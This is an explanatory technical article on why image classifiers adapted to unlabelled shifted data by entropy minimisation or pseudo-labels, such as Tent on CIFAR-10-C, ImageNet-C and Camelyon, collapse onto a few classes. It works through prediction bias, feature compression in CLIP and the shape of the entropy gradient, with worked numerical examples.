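# Why classifiers adapted without labels collapse onto a few classes, and the regularisers that counter it

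## What does it mean for an adapted classifier to collapse?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or lorry. It learns from labelled pictures, and its accuracy usually drops when later pictures look different because of fog, a new camera or another hospital's scanner. One remedy is to keep training the classifier on the new pictures. These have no labels, so the classifier has to learn from its own predictions. This often raises accuracy by a wide margin, but sometimes the classifier ends up assigning nearly every picture to one or a few classes, whatever the pictures show. Researchers call this collapse, and many of the defences against it are regularisers, extra terms in the training objective that penalise it.

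### Classifiers and shifts

A modern classifier has two parts. The feature extractor φ turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features, and the decision layer h turns those features into one score for each of the K classes, so that the whole model is f(x) = h(φ(x)). After training, as Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, describe it, inputs of one class typically sit close together in feature space, and the decision layer draws boundaries between the groups. The softmax function then converts the scores s into probabilities that add up to one:

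pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts the first class. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, compute their scores differently. The score of a class is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the features of a short text naming the class, divided by a constant called the temperature (Kang and Guo, 2026, *CAMA*). The softmax step is the same.

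The source model is the classifier as its developers trained it, and the target domain is the new, unlabelled data. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the target data in the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels. This distribution factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and each factor can change separately. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when fog changes how a cat looks in a photograph but not the label "cat". Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common among a screening clinic's patients. Xiao and Snoek (2024) list two rarer kinds in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* and find that the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift. Real shifts often combine the two main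 kinds, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

The distinction matters for collapse. If a classifier starts to predict "diseased" twice as often, more patients may actually have the disease, or the classifier may be misclassifying images from a new scanner. Without labels, the two cases can look alike.

### Three settings for adaptation

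Methods differ in the data they can use, and therefore in how much they can safely change.

| Setting | Data available during adaptation | Passes over the target data | Parameters usually updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation with source data | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Many | The whole network |
| Source-free domain adaptation | The whole unlabelled target dataset | Many | The feature extractor, with the decision layer frozen |
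| Test-time adaptation | The current batch of target data | One, usually with one step per batch | Scales and shifts in the normalisation layers |

Papers use these names differently. For example, Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, treat source-free domain adaptation as a branch of test-time adaptation. The last column also has exceptions. SHOT, an early source-free method, fits the table because it freezes the decision layer and trains the feature extractor, using pseudo-labels and information maximisation, which encourages confident but varied predictions. However, Niu and colleagues describe test-time methods, such as CoTTA and MEMO, that update every parameter. They warn that updating more parameters can correct more kinds of error and also does more damage when the training signal is wrong.

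Training on labelled source data during adaptation discourages collapse, because a model that began to classify everything as a cat would get the labelled examples wrong and its training loss would rise. Source-free and test-time methods don't have this safeguard. Some test-time protocols restore the source model before each new domain, while continual adaptation keeps the updated parameters, so errors carry over from one domain to the next.

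### Entropy and pseudo-labels

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a vector of probabilities p it is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With three classes and natural logarithms, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has entropy 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. An even split across the classes has the maximum entropy, log 3 = 1.10, and the confident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has entropy 0.11. Entropy minimisation trains a model to lower this number on unlabelled inputs. The method is attractive because the formula needs no labels, but this also means that a confident wrong prediction scores as well as an equally confident right one.

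The idea predates test-time adaptation. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added an entropy term, weighted by λ, to an ordinary loss on labelled examples. They argued that unlabelled data help most when the classes are well separated, so that a good boundary runs through a sparsely populated region where few inputs are ambiguous. On artificial two-class problems, logistic regression with the entropy term averaged 14.1% errors, against 14.9% without it and 10.4% when every label was known. They also built a case in which the true boundary cut through the clusters. The term did almost no harm there because cross-validation set λ close to zero, but this safeguard requires labelled data.

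Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, dropped the labelled loss and made entropy the whole objective. Tent works through the normalisation layers, which standardise each channel of features by a mean and a standard deviation and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β. It first discards the means and standard deviations from the source data. For each incoming batch it then does the following:

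1. It runs the batch through the network, computing new means and standard deviations from the batch itself.
2. It outputs the predictions.
3. It computes the entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. It takes one gradient step, which affects the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and everything else stays fixed, including the decision layer. At the highest corruption severity, Tent cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 40.8% to 14.3% and on CIFAR-100-C from 67.2% to 37.3%. Much of that gain came from the first step, re-estimating the normalisation statistics, which reduced the errors to 17.3% and 42.6% without the entropy term.

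Wang and colleagues recognised that minimising entropy on a single input has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to whichever class is already most likely. They relied on batches to prevent this, because the same parameters have to serve every input in the batch. But shared parameters still allow a solution in which every input gets the same confident answer. Results since 2020 have varied much more than the first ones. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent used the same 50-layer network to reach 69.80% accuracy on ImageNet images with altered brightness and 1.48% on images with added fog.

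The other common signal is the pseudo-label. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label and chooses it again at every weight update. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the pseudo-label is the first class and the loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36, which falls towards zero as the predicted probability of that class rises. Lee argues that the method is in effect equivalent to entropy minimisation, and Grandvalet and Bengio had earlier identified self-training, an older, related method, as the case λ = 1 of their criterion. Lee also kept a loss on labelled data, and with 100 labelled handwritten digits, adding pseudo-labels reduced the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%. In the Tent experiments, which had no labels, pseudo-labels did slightly worse than entropy minimisation, with errors of 15.7% and 41.2% on the two CIFAR benchmarks.

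### Collapse and its measures

The batch prediction matrix has one row for each of the B inputs in a batch and one column for each class. Row i is the prediction pᵢ for input i and sums to one. The average of the rows is the mean prediction, p̄ = (1/B) Σᵢ pᵢ. Entropy minimisation works on each row separately, but collapse is visible in the columns, because a few classes hold most of the mean prediction. Kang and Guo therefore base their analysis on the mean prediction.

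Nielen and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it outputs only one or a few classes whatever the input, and Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use the word in much the same way. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) defines it formally: a model has collapsed if, for some set of classes that occur in the data, the probability that it predicts any of them tends to zero. This definition covers partial collapse but fits the everyday meaning poorly in edge cases. It includes a 1,000-class model that loses a single rare class, though its accuracy barely changes, but excludes a model that puts 90% of inputs into one class and still assigns a small, steady share to each of the others. The looser meaning is more useful in practice. Collapse is total when the model assigns every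 input to one class, and partial when it assigns most inputs to a few classes. Entropy minimisation caused nearly total collapse in one model, which labelled 99.3% of foggy images "geyser".

Consider six pictures, two each of cats, dogs and lorries, and the predictions of a healthy and a collapsed model.

| Picture | Healthy model (cat, dog, lorry) | Collapsed model (cat, dog, lorry) |
|---|---|---|
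| Cat 1 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Cat 2 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Dog 1 | 0.14, 0.80, 0.06 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Dog 2 | 0.16, 0.70, 0.14 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Lorry 1 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.02, 0.06 |
| Lorry 2 | 0.06, 0.20, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.01, 0.05 |
| Mean prediction | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 |

Three measures distinguish the two batches. The top-class share, which is the fraction of inputs assigned to the most-predicted class, is 2/6 = 0.33 for the healthy model and 6/6 = 1 for the collapsed one. The number of classes predicted is 3 for the healthy model and 1 for the collapsed one. The entropy of the mean prediction is 1.10 for the healthy model, the maximum for three classes, and 0.27 for the collapsed one. The exponential of this entropy gives a rough count of the classes in use, here 3.0 and 1.3.

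Tent minimises the average entropy of the individual rows, which is 0.61 for the healthy batch and 0.25 for the collapsed one. Its objective therefore favours the collapsed model, even though that model gets only two of the six predictions right and the healthy model gets all six right.

All three measures need some care. A batch of 64 images can contain at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a low count in one batch means little. Nielen and colleagues keep a running average of the class frequencies over many batches. No single threshold works everywhere either. If all six pictures had been cats, the right-hand column would show a perfect classifier. Predictions should be compared with the true class frequencies, but these are unknown at test time. Published formulas also differ. Lim and colleagues average the raw scores over the batch before applying softmax, which generally does not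 give the mean prediction, while *The Batch Size Can Be One* measures a top-class share on a stored bank of examples.

Two other phenomena have similar names. Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, occurs late in ordinary supervised training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point and the points for different classes spread out evenly, which makes the classes easier to distinguish. "Model collapse" usually refers to the degradation of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. Over successive generations, these models lose the rarer parts of the original data. An adapted classifier, by contrast, trains on real inputs and generates only the labels itself.

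### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on collapse comes from a few public image collections. According to Wang and colleagues, the makers of the three corruption benchmarks applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity to copies of existing test images.

- CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 small test images in 10 classes, under each corruption.
- CIFAR-100-C is built in the same way, with 100 classes.
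- ImageNet-C applies the corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, which cover 1,000 classes.
- Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, divided into four domains: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs.
- VisDA-C has 12 classes, with about 152,000 computer-rendered images as the source and about 55,000 real photographs as the target.

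## Why does a shift make a model favour a few classes before it adapts?

The model that labelled 99.3% of foggy images "geyser" after entropy minimisation had already given that label to 25.5% of them before it adapted, although only 0.2% showed a geyser. Nielen and colleagues call this kind of skew "prediction bias" and regard it as the root cause of collapse. They say it arises because the shift moves the features while the decision layer stays as it was after source training.

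### Moving features and a fixed boundary

Because the decision layer is fixed, each class keeps the same region of feature space. Under a shift, some groups of inputs remain inside their own region, while others drift towards a neighbouring class and partly cross the boundary. The neighbouring class then absorbs inputs that belong elsewhere:

predicted share = true share + share wrongly gained − share wrongly lost

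Errors therefore make a model favour some classes only if they don't cancel out. Suppose a classifier separates normal tissue from tumours using a single feature, with the boundary at 0. The two classes are equally common, and their feature values are normally distributed with means of −1 for normal tissue and +1 for tumours, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier gets 98% of samples right and predicts each class half the time.

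Suppose a new scanner lowers every value by 0.8. The tumour average falls to 0.2, so the classifier labels 34% of tumours as normal, but it still labels almost no normal tissue as tumour. It predicts "normal" 67% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 83%. If a different scanner instead doubled the standard deviation and left both averages unchanged, 16% of each class would be misclassified. Accuracy would fall to 84%, but the predictions would stay evenly split. The domain gap, measured by lost accuracy, is nearly the same for both scanners, but only the one that shifts the averages biases the predictions.

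### Predictions before and after adaptation

Nielen and colleagues compared predicted and true class frequencies under four shifts, two mild and two severe. They used a 50-layer network whose normalisation layers don't depend on the batch. For the two medical shifts, they trained it on tissue images from one hospital in WILDS-Camelyon, a collection of breast-cancer image patches from five hospitals with different stains and scanners. For the other two, they used one trained on ImageNet. They counted predictions on a held-out 20% of each target domain, before and after entropy minimisation.

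| Shift | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, Hospital 2 to Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | Stable |
| Camelyon, Hospital 2 to Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% | Collapse |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, level 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | Stable |
| ImageNet-C, fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% | Collapse |

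In both collapses, the model was already predicting the class that took over well above its true share before it adapted. Entropy minimisation amplified these large biases but reduced a smaller one at Hospital 4.

When a model predicts a class more often than it occurs, the excess also sets a minimum error rate. At Hospital 5 the excess is 35.4 percentage points, so the model could have classified at most 64.6% of the patches correctly. Its measured accuracy there, averaged over the two classes, was 64.2%, so almost all its errors must have been tumours classified as normal. Together, the excess and the accuracy imply that it recognised about 99% of normal patches but only about 29% of tumours.

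The two Hospital 4 figures can't both come from the same model on the same patches. An excess of 13 points would limit accuracy to about 87%, but Nielen and colleagues report 92.2% for this pair of hospitals, which would allow an excess of only about 8 points. On either figure, the bias is far smaller than at Hospital 5.

The severity of a shift depends on both the source model and the target. A network of the same design trained on Hospital 3 reached 96.4% at Hospital 5, while the one trained on Hospital 2 reached 64.2% there.

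Four cases can illustrate the link between initial bias and collapse, but they can't establish its cause. The severe shifts also reduced accuracy more, and the two ImageNet-C cases differ in both type and level of corruption. The remedy in the same paper provides somewhat stronger support, because giving over-predicted classes less weight prevented collapse on every pair of hospitals. The explanation for the geysers is more speculative. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes images look like geysers, which is plausible, but the table alone can't confirm it.

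Kang and Guo tested two other supervised classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, where each class makes up 10% of the images. Under corruption, the share of predictions going to the most-predicted class rose from 10% to 25% for a ConvNeXt network and to 16% for a vision transformer. After adaptation with Tent, it was 20% for both. Tent reduced the larger bias and increased the smaller one, so the size of the initial bias does not determine what happens during adaptation.

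Part of the evidence for this geometry comes from Nielen and colleagues' two-dimensional projections of the features, in which the normal and tumour groups merge, but such projections can distort distances. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the movement directly. In a supervised classifier, the decision layer holds one weight vector per class, and training pulls each input's features towards the vector of its own class. Chen and colleagues scaled features and weight vectors to unit length and computed the distances between them for ImageNet images with added noise or snow. The features of misclassified images lay far from the true class's vector and closer to the predicted class's vector, and the gap widened as the corruption grew more severe.

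Part of this result is true almost by definition, since this type of classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the features. The widening gap is more informative, because it shows that stronger corruption moves the misclassified images further into the wrong region. But these distances explain the errors, not the bias towards a few classes, because they don't measure whether the misclassified images are spread across many classes or concentrated in one.

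### Feature compression in vision-language models

In vision-language models such as CLIP, corruption has a further effect, which is to make the features of different images more alike. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, documented this for CLIP. They call it variance collapse, but it concerns the features rather than the predictions, and feature compression is the less confusing name. They measured two quantities:

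- The between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean feature to the overall mean.
- The within-class variance is the average squared distance from each image's feature to the mean of its own class.

Within-class and between-class variance both fell as corruption severity rose, for all 15 types of corruption. Lower within-class variance would normally help a classifier, because it makes each class more compact, but here the classes also moved closer together, which outweighed that benefit. Across 76 settings of CIFAR-100-C (15 corruptions at five levels, plus the clean images), accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with between-class variance and 0.86 with within-class variance, so settings with more compact classes tended to have lower accuracy.

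Bao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of two equally common classes. Each image's representation has four parts, whose squared lengths are m for the part that identifies the class, a for content unrelated to the class, s²d for an effect of the corruption that is identical in every image, and s²n for random noise. The severity is s. CLIP scales every feature vector to length one, so with many images the variances approach

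between-class variance = m / (m + a + s²d + s²n)

within-class variance = (a + s²n) / (m + a + s²d + s²n)

With m = 20, a = 60, d = 100 and n = 20, raising s from 0 to 1 lowers the between-class variance from 0.25 to 0.10 and the within-class variance from 0.75 to 0.40. The vector's total length is fixed, so as the shared effect of the corruption takes up more of it, less is left for the differences between images. Between-class variance falls unless d and n are both zero, but within-class variance falls only if d is large enough relative to the noise (d > mn/a).

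This explains why the features move closer together, but not why the predictions favour one class. In the simplified model, the two classes shrink symmetrically towards their common centre, so the predictions favour neither.

Kang and Guo connect compression to the predictions. They measure compression by the mean pairwise cosine, the average cosine similarity between the features of two images over all pairs. A value of 1 means that all features point in the same direction. For CLIP, it rose from 0.79 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.92 under the strongest Gaussian noise. The total variance of a large set of unit-length vectors is one minus this number, so the variance fell from 0.21 to 0.08, a drop of more than 60%. The clean value is already high because contrastive vision-language models confine their image features to a narrow cone. The simplified model of Bao and colleagues leaves this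 out.

Across the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the mean cosine ranged from about 0.82 for the mildest corruption to 0.92 for noise, and it correlated at 0.91 with the accuracy that CLIP lost before any adaptation. That correlation concerns accuracy, not bias, and a stronger corruption could cause both compression and errors without one leading to the other. Raising the level of Gaussian noise step by step gave more direct evidence, as compression and the top-class share grew together.

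Kang and Guo repeated the measurements on seven models, and all 15 corruptions raised the cosine in every model. The table separates the corruptions on which Tent later put more than half of the images into one class.

| Model | Clean images | Corruptions with later collapse | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.789 | 0.907 (4 corruptions) | 0.844 (11) |
| SigLIP | 0.713 | 0.868 (6) | 0.785 (9) |
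| MetaCLIP | 0.704 | none | 0.792 (15) |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.431 | 0.698 (1) | 0.611 (14) |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 0.457 | 0.679 (11) | 0.598 (4) |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.786 | 0.879 (15) | none |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.852 | 0.912 (15) | none |

In each model that collapsed under some corruptions but not others, the corruptions that led to collapse had compressed the features more. But no single cosine threshold predicts collapse across models. ConvNeXt-CLIP collapsed at an average cosine of 0.679, which is below CLIP's value on clean images, while MetaCLIP averaged 0.792 under corruption and never collapsed. The size of the increase doesn't predict collapse across models either. EVA-CLIP's cosine rose by 0.18 on the 14 corruptions it survived, while CLIP's rose by only 0.12 on the four that made it collapse.

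### What CAMA's proposition can explain

Kang and Guo also prove a result, Proposition 1, about how compression concentrates predictions. Suppose that all image features in a batch lie within a distance ε of one common direction. Let k* be the class whose text feature is closest to that direction, and let the margin ρ be its lead in cosine similarity over the runner-up. With K classes and temperature τ, if ρ > 2ε, the mean prediction for k* satisfies

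p̄(k*) ≥ 1 − (K − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

The proof uses the fact that moving a feature by at most ε changes its cosine with any text feature by at most ε. The lead of k* over another class can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so every image still ranks k* first. Dividing the remaining lead by the temperature gives the smallest possible gap in the scores, and applying the softmax to that gap gives the bound.

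For 10 classes, a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.05 and a radius of 0.01, the remaining lead is 0.03 and the score gap is 3. The bound is 1 − 9 × e⁻³ = 0.55, so one class must receive at least 55% of the mean prediction. Doubling the radius to 0.02 reduces the gap to 1 and makes the bound negative, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The measured features are far less compact than this. If their mean pairwise cosine is 0.92, the average feature vector has length √0.92 = 0.959, and the features' average cosine with any direction can't exceed that. The squared distance between two unit vectors is two minus twice their cosine, so the average squared distance from the common direction is at least 2 − 2 × 0.959 = 0.082. At least one feature must lie √0.082 = 0.286 or more away. The radius is therefore at least about 0.28, and the margin would have to exceed about 0.57.

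CLIP's margins are unlikely to be nearly that large. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) found only a small margin between the descriptions of right and wrong classes, and adding three well-chosen class names sharply lowered CLIP's accuracy. That margin is a different quantity from ρ, the lead of k* at the common direction. But the cosines between CLIP's image and text features are generally low, even for matching pairs. If k* had a cosine of 0.30, for example, every other class would need a cosine of −0.27 or lower for the margin to reach 0.57.

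A low temperature strengthens the bound for a given margin, but training at a low temperature also makes the margin smaller. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) finds smaller margins in models trained at a temperature of 0.01 than in models trained at 0.07.

The accuracy figures rule out the premise more directly. If it held, every image in the batch would get the same label, and accuracy on ten equally common classes would be about 10%. CLIP still classified 37.9% of the images correctly before adaptation under the Gaussian noise that raised the cosine to 0.92. Kang and Guo acknowledge in their appendix that the concentration is "only partial" under weaker compression, but their proposition includes no estimate for that case. With a margin of 0.05, the proposition would apply only at a mean cosine above 0.999.

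The bound is so strict because it allows every feature to deviate in the most damaging direction. A rough calculation for two classes shows what compression might do in a more typical case. Suppose class A's lead over class B is normally distributed across images, with a mean of one tenth of its standard deviation. Class A then gets 54% of the predictions. Reducing the total variance from 0.21 to 0.08, equally in all directions, cuts the standard deviation by 38% but raises A's share only to 56%. If the corruption also moves the common centre towards A, so that the mean lead becomes half the original standard deviation, A's share is 69% without compression and 79% with it.

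Under these assumptions, compression has little effect on predictions that start out nearly balanced. It has more effect once the corruption has moved the features towards one class, as Nielen and colleagues suggest fog moves them towards the geyser class. Proposition 1 therefore explains why the bias favours the class whose text feature lies nearest the common centre, but not the measured size of the bias.

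## Why does training on its own predictions make the bias worse?

Entropy minimisation turned the bias towards "geyser" on foggy images into a collapse, but it reduced the smaller bias at Hospital 4. The same gradient can produce both outcomes. For each input, it raises the probability of the class the model already ranks highest. Because the inputs share parameters, the result for a whole batch depends on how their gradients combine.

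### The entropy gradient

The scores that go into the softmax are also called logits. When the score sₖ of class k rises slightly, the probability pₖ grows at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ), and every other probability pⱼ shrinks at the rate pⱼpₖ. Putting these rates into the entropy formula gives

∂H/∂sₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

Gradient descent on the entropy H changes each class's score in proportion to pₖ(log pₖ + H), where pₖ is the class's predicted probability. A score therefore rises only when pₖ is larger than exp(−H). For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), H is 0.80 and exp(−H) is 0.45, so only the first class's score rises. The three scores change by +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15 times the step size. Kang and Guo prove that the top class always gets the largest increase. If the scores could move freely, its lead over every less likely class would grow with each step.

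With two classes, A and B, a single logit z is enough. It is the lead of A over B, and the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The entropy changes with p at the rate −z, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Descent therefore moves z by

z · p(1 − p)

times the step size. The push has the same sign as z, so it always leads away from zero, where the model is undecided. It is weak near zero, peaks at 0.22 when z is about 1.54 (p = 0.82), and fades again for very confident predictions. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) lists two flaws of the classical entropy loss: "reward collapse", which limits the contribution of high-certainty inputs, and "easy-class bias", which favours dominant classes.

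### Four inputs and one shared parameter

Suppose a batch has two inputs of each class, and a shift has moved one of the B inputs across the boundary.

| Input | True class | Logit z | Probability of A | Push z·p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.88 | +0.210 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.73 | +0.197 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.118 |
| 4 | B | −1 | 0.27 | −0.197 |
| Average | | | | +0.082 |

If each logit could move separately, the fourth input would become more confidently B. But if the only trainable parameter is a bias b, which adds the same amount to all four logits, its push is the average of the four logits' pushes, +0.082, towards the majority class A. With a step size of 1, b reaches 0.995 after nine steps, and the tenth step moves the fourth input across the boundary into A.

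The push also grows from 0.082 to 0.142 as the fourth input nears the boundary, partly because that input's opposing push weakens. Once it has crossed, all four inputs push in the same direction, so nothing opposes further growth. Accuracy has by then fallen from 75% to 50%, while the average entropy, initially 0.55, keeps falling towards zero.

The shifts β in a network's normalisation layers are similarly shared, since each one changes the features of every input. Nielen and colleagues add that inputs with similar features receive similar gradients, so entropy minimisation moves whole groups rather than correcting individual inputs. At Hospital 5, where the source model already labelled most tumours as normal, training tightened the mixed group on the "normal" side of the boundary. This drew in more of the ambiguous patches, and each update started from a more biased state than the last.

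A majority is not enough to cause collapse, however. With logits of 3, 3, 3 and −3 and the same shared bias, the first push is again positive, at +0.068. But as b grows, the predictions for the three majority inputs become so confident that their pushes fade, while the fourth input's opposing push gets stronger. The bias settles at about 1.01, where the fourth input still has a probability of 0.88 of being B. Training would switch that input to the other class only if a disturbance raised b above about 2.8.

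Entropy minimisation can also undo part of a shift. If two inputs have logits of 3 and −3 and a shift adds 0.5 to both, the average push is −0.04, opposite to the shift. This may be what happened at Hospital 4. Unlike in the first example, few inputs lie near the boundary, and Grandvalet and Bengio expected unlabelled data to help under that condition.

The first example also favours collapse because it lets training change only a shared bias. Increasing a shared scale, which multiplies all four logits by the same factor, lowers the entropy without changing any prediction. If training could change both, the first step would raise the scale by 0.218 and the bias by 0.082, and the fourth input would move away from the boundary. Collapse therefore also depends on which parameters a method trains and how far each can lower the loss.

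### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label turns the prediction into a fixed target. For an input predicted as A, descent on −log p moves the logit by 1 − p. For an input predicted as B, descent on −log(1 − p) moves it by −p. The average push over the table's four inputs is +0.124, which is in the same direction as the entropy push and somewhat larger.

The entropy gradient shrinks to zero as an input approaches the decision boundary, whereas the pseudo-label gradient is largest there. In the four-input example, pseudo-labels therefore stop the bias from growing past 0.74, just before the fourth input crosses. This protection is weak; if each of the other three inputs appears twice, the fourth does cross. Its pseudo-label then changes to A, and it increases the bias along with the majority.

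Real models show the same similarity. Kang and Guo compared two methods on CLIP: Tent, and RPL, which uses pseudo-labels and a loss designed to tolerate wrong ones. On the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 44.7% without adaptation to 24.0% with Tent and 24.5% with RPL. On the weather corruptions, it rose from 76.5% to 84.8% with Tent and 85.3% with RPL. The two methods differed more on the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, where accuracy without adaptation was 11.9%. Tent halved it, while RPL lowered it only to 10.0%.

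The table shows how much the bias grew in the same experiments, averaged over the CIFAR-10-C corruptions on which Tent put more than half of the images into one class. Each class actually makes up 10% of the images.

| Model | Mean cosine, before → after Tent | Top-class share after Tent | Accuracy, before → after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 80.1% | 43.7% → 23.1% |
| SigLIP | 0.87 → 0.89 | 76.9% | 40.6% → 26.4% |
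| EVA-CLIP | 0.70 → 0.93 | 60.7% | 73.8% → 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 0.68 → 0.89 | 72.8% | 58.8% → 31.4% |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 95.8% | 35.1% → 12.1% |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 94.6% | 42.5% → 13.0% |

Tent made the features more alike in all six models, so this compression both precedes collapse and partly results from it. The effect is clearest in EVA-CLIP, though on a single corruption.

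### What a low loss implies

Kang and Guo state the end point of this process as their Proposition 2. If every input in a batch ranks the same class k* first, and L is the average entropy of the predictions, then the mean prediction for k* satisfies

p̄(k*) ≥ exp(−L)

The entropy H of a prediction is a weighted average of −log pₖ over the classes, and none of the values being averaged is smaller than −log(max pₖ). So H ≥ −log(max pₖ), and the largest probability is at least exp(−H). The model ranks k* first for every input, so the largest probability in each row of the batch is that of k*. The average probability of k* over the batch is therefore at least the average of exp(−H). Because exp(−x) is convex, that average is at least exp(−average H), which proves the bound.

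We can check this bound on the collapsed batch of six pictures from the first section. All six rank "cat" first and their average entropy is 0.25, so "cat" must have at least exp(−0.25) = 0.78 of the mean prediction. Its actual share is 0.94. As the loss approaches zero, the bound approaches one, so the predictions collapse entirely onto "cat".

The premise does much of the work here. If only a fraction m of the inputs rank k* first, the same argument gives

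p̄(k*) ≥ m · exp(−L/m)

and at zero loss this guarantees no more than m. For the foggy images, where 25.5% of the predictions were "geyser" at the start, a loss of zero is compatible with a share of 25.5%. The proposition therefore doesn't account for the growth from 25.5% to 99.3%. That growth requires inputs to change sides, as the fourth input did. Kang and Guo argue that training preserves the premise once it holds, because the gradient widens the lead of the top class in each input. They derive the premise itself from their Proposition 1, whose conditions CLIP's measured features don't meet.

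### The two phases of entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation can improve a model's accuracy even when it adapts only to images the model initially misclassifies. This is unexpected if the gradient strengthens whatever the model already predicts, because the method should then depend on the model being mostly right. Wang and colleagues had motivated Tent by observing that confident predictions are more often correct. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at level 3. They set some images aside for evaluation and deleted from the rest every image that the model initially classified correctly. After up to 1,000 iterations of Tent, accuracy on the held-out images had risen by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 points when they deleted nothing.

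The deleted images made up 45% of the set and were the ones the model was most certain about. Their entropy averaged 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the full set, which implies about 3.65 for the remaining images. Even after deleting every image whose true class was among the model's ten best guesses, Press and colleagues measured a gain of 7.88 points.

So the benefit can't come mainly from reinforcing correct answers. Wrong predictions still carry information about which images belong together, and because the parameters are shared, moving such a group can bring other images back to the right side of a boundary. But Gaussian noise at level 3 is a mild shift, and Nielen and colleagues found almost no initial bias and no collapse under the same noise, although in a different network. The experiment shows that initial errors can be harmless, but it doesn't show that they stay harmless when most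 of the wrong predictions are for the same class.

Press and colleagues then followed a 50-layer network for 50,000 iterations of Tent on corrupted images from three benchmarks. They restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes and grouped the features into 16 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Two measures tracked the clusters:

- The Silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A high score means tight, well-separated clusters.
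- The shift distance pairs each cluster centre with the mean feature of one class on clean ImageNet validation images, choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance. That average is the shift distance.

On each dataset, accuracy first rose and later fell. The Silhouette score increased in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so the clusters kept tightening even while accuracy fell. In the first phase, the shift distance barely changed, and larger gains in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, the shift distance grew, and the more it grew, the more accuracy tended to fall (a correlation of −0.79 between the two changes). Press and colleagues conclude that tighter clusters help as long as they stay close to the features the decision layer was trained on.

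This correlation is consistent with drift causing the errors, but doesn't prove that it does. Press and colleagues defined the two phases by whether accuracy rose or fell, and features would also move away from the class means in a model collapsing for some other reason. Later in the paper, they use the number of changed predictions to estimate accuracy without labels.

### Late drift and early bias

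Press and colleagues place the failure late in training, while Nielen and colleagues trace it to a bias present before the first update. The time scales explain part of the difference. At 64 images per batch, one pass over 50,000 corrupted images takes about 780 updates, and in the fog run Tent concentrated its predictions on a single class within a few hundred updates. Press and colleagues' runs were more than 60 times as long as one pass. A large initial bias can cause an early collapse, but a model that performs well at first may still fail much later.

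A small simulation by Press and colleagues suggests that a bad start can also cause a delayed failure. They drew points from several Gaussian clusters and let the points move as a clustering algorithm repeatedly assigned them to centres. When the centres were in the right places, the points converged to the correct clusters. When the centres were shifted, the clusters looked good at first but later mixed points from different classes.

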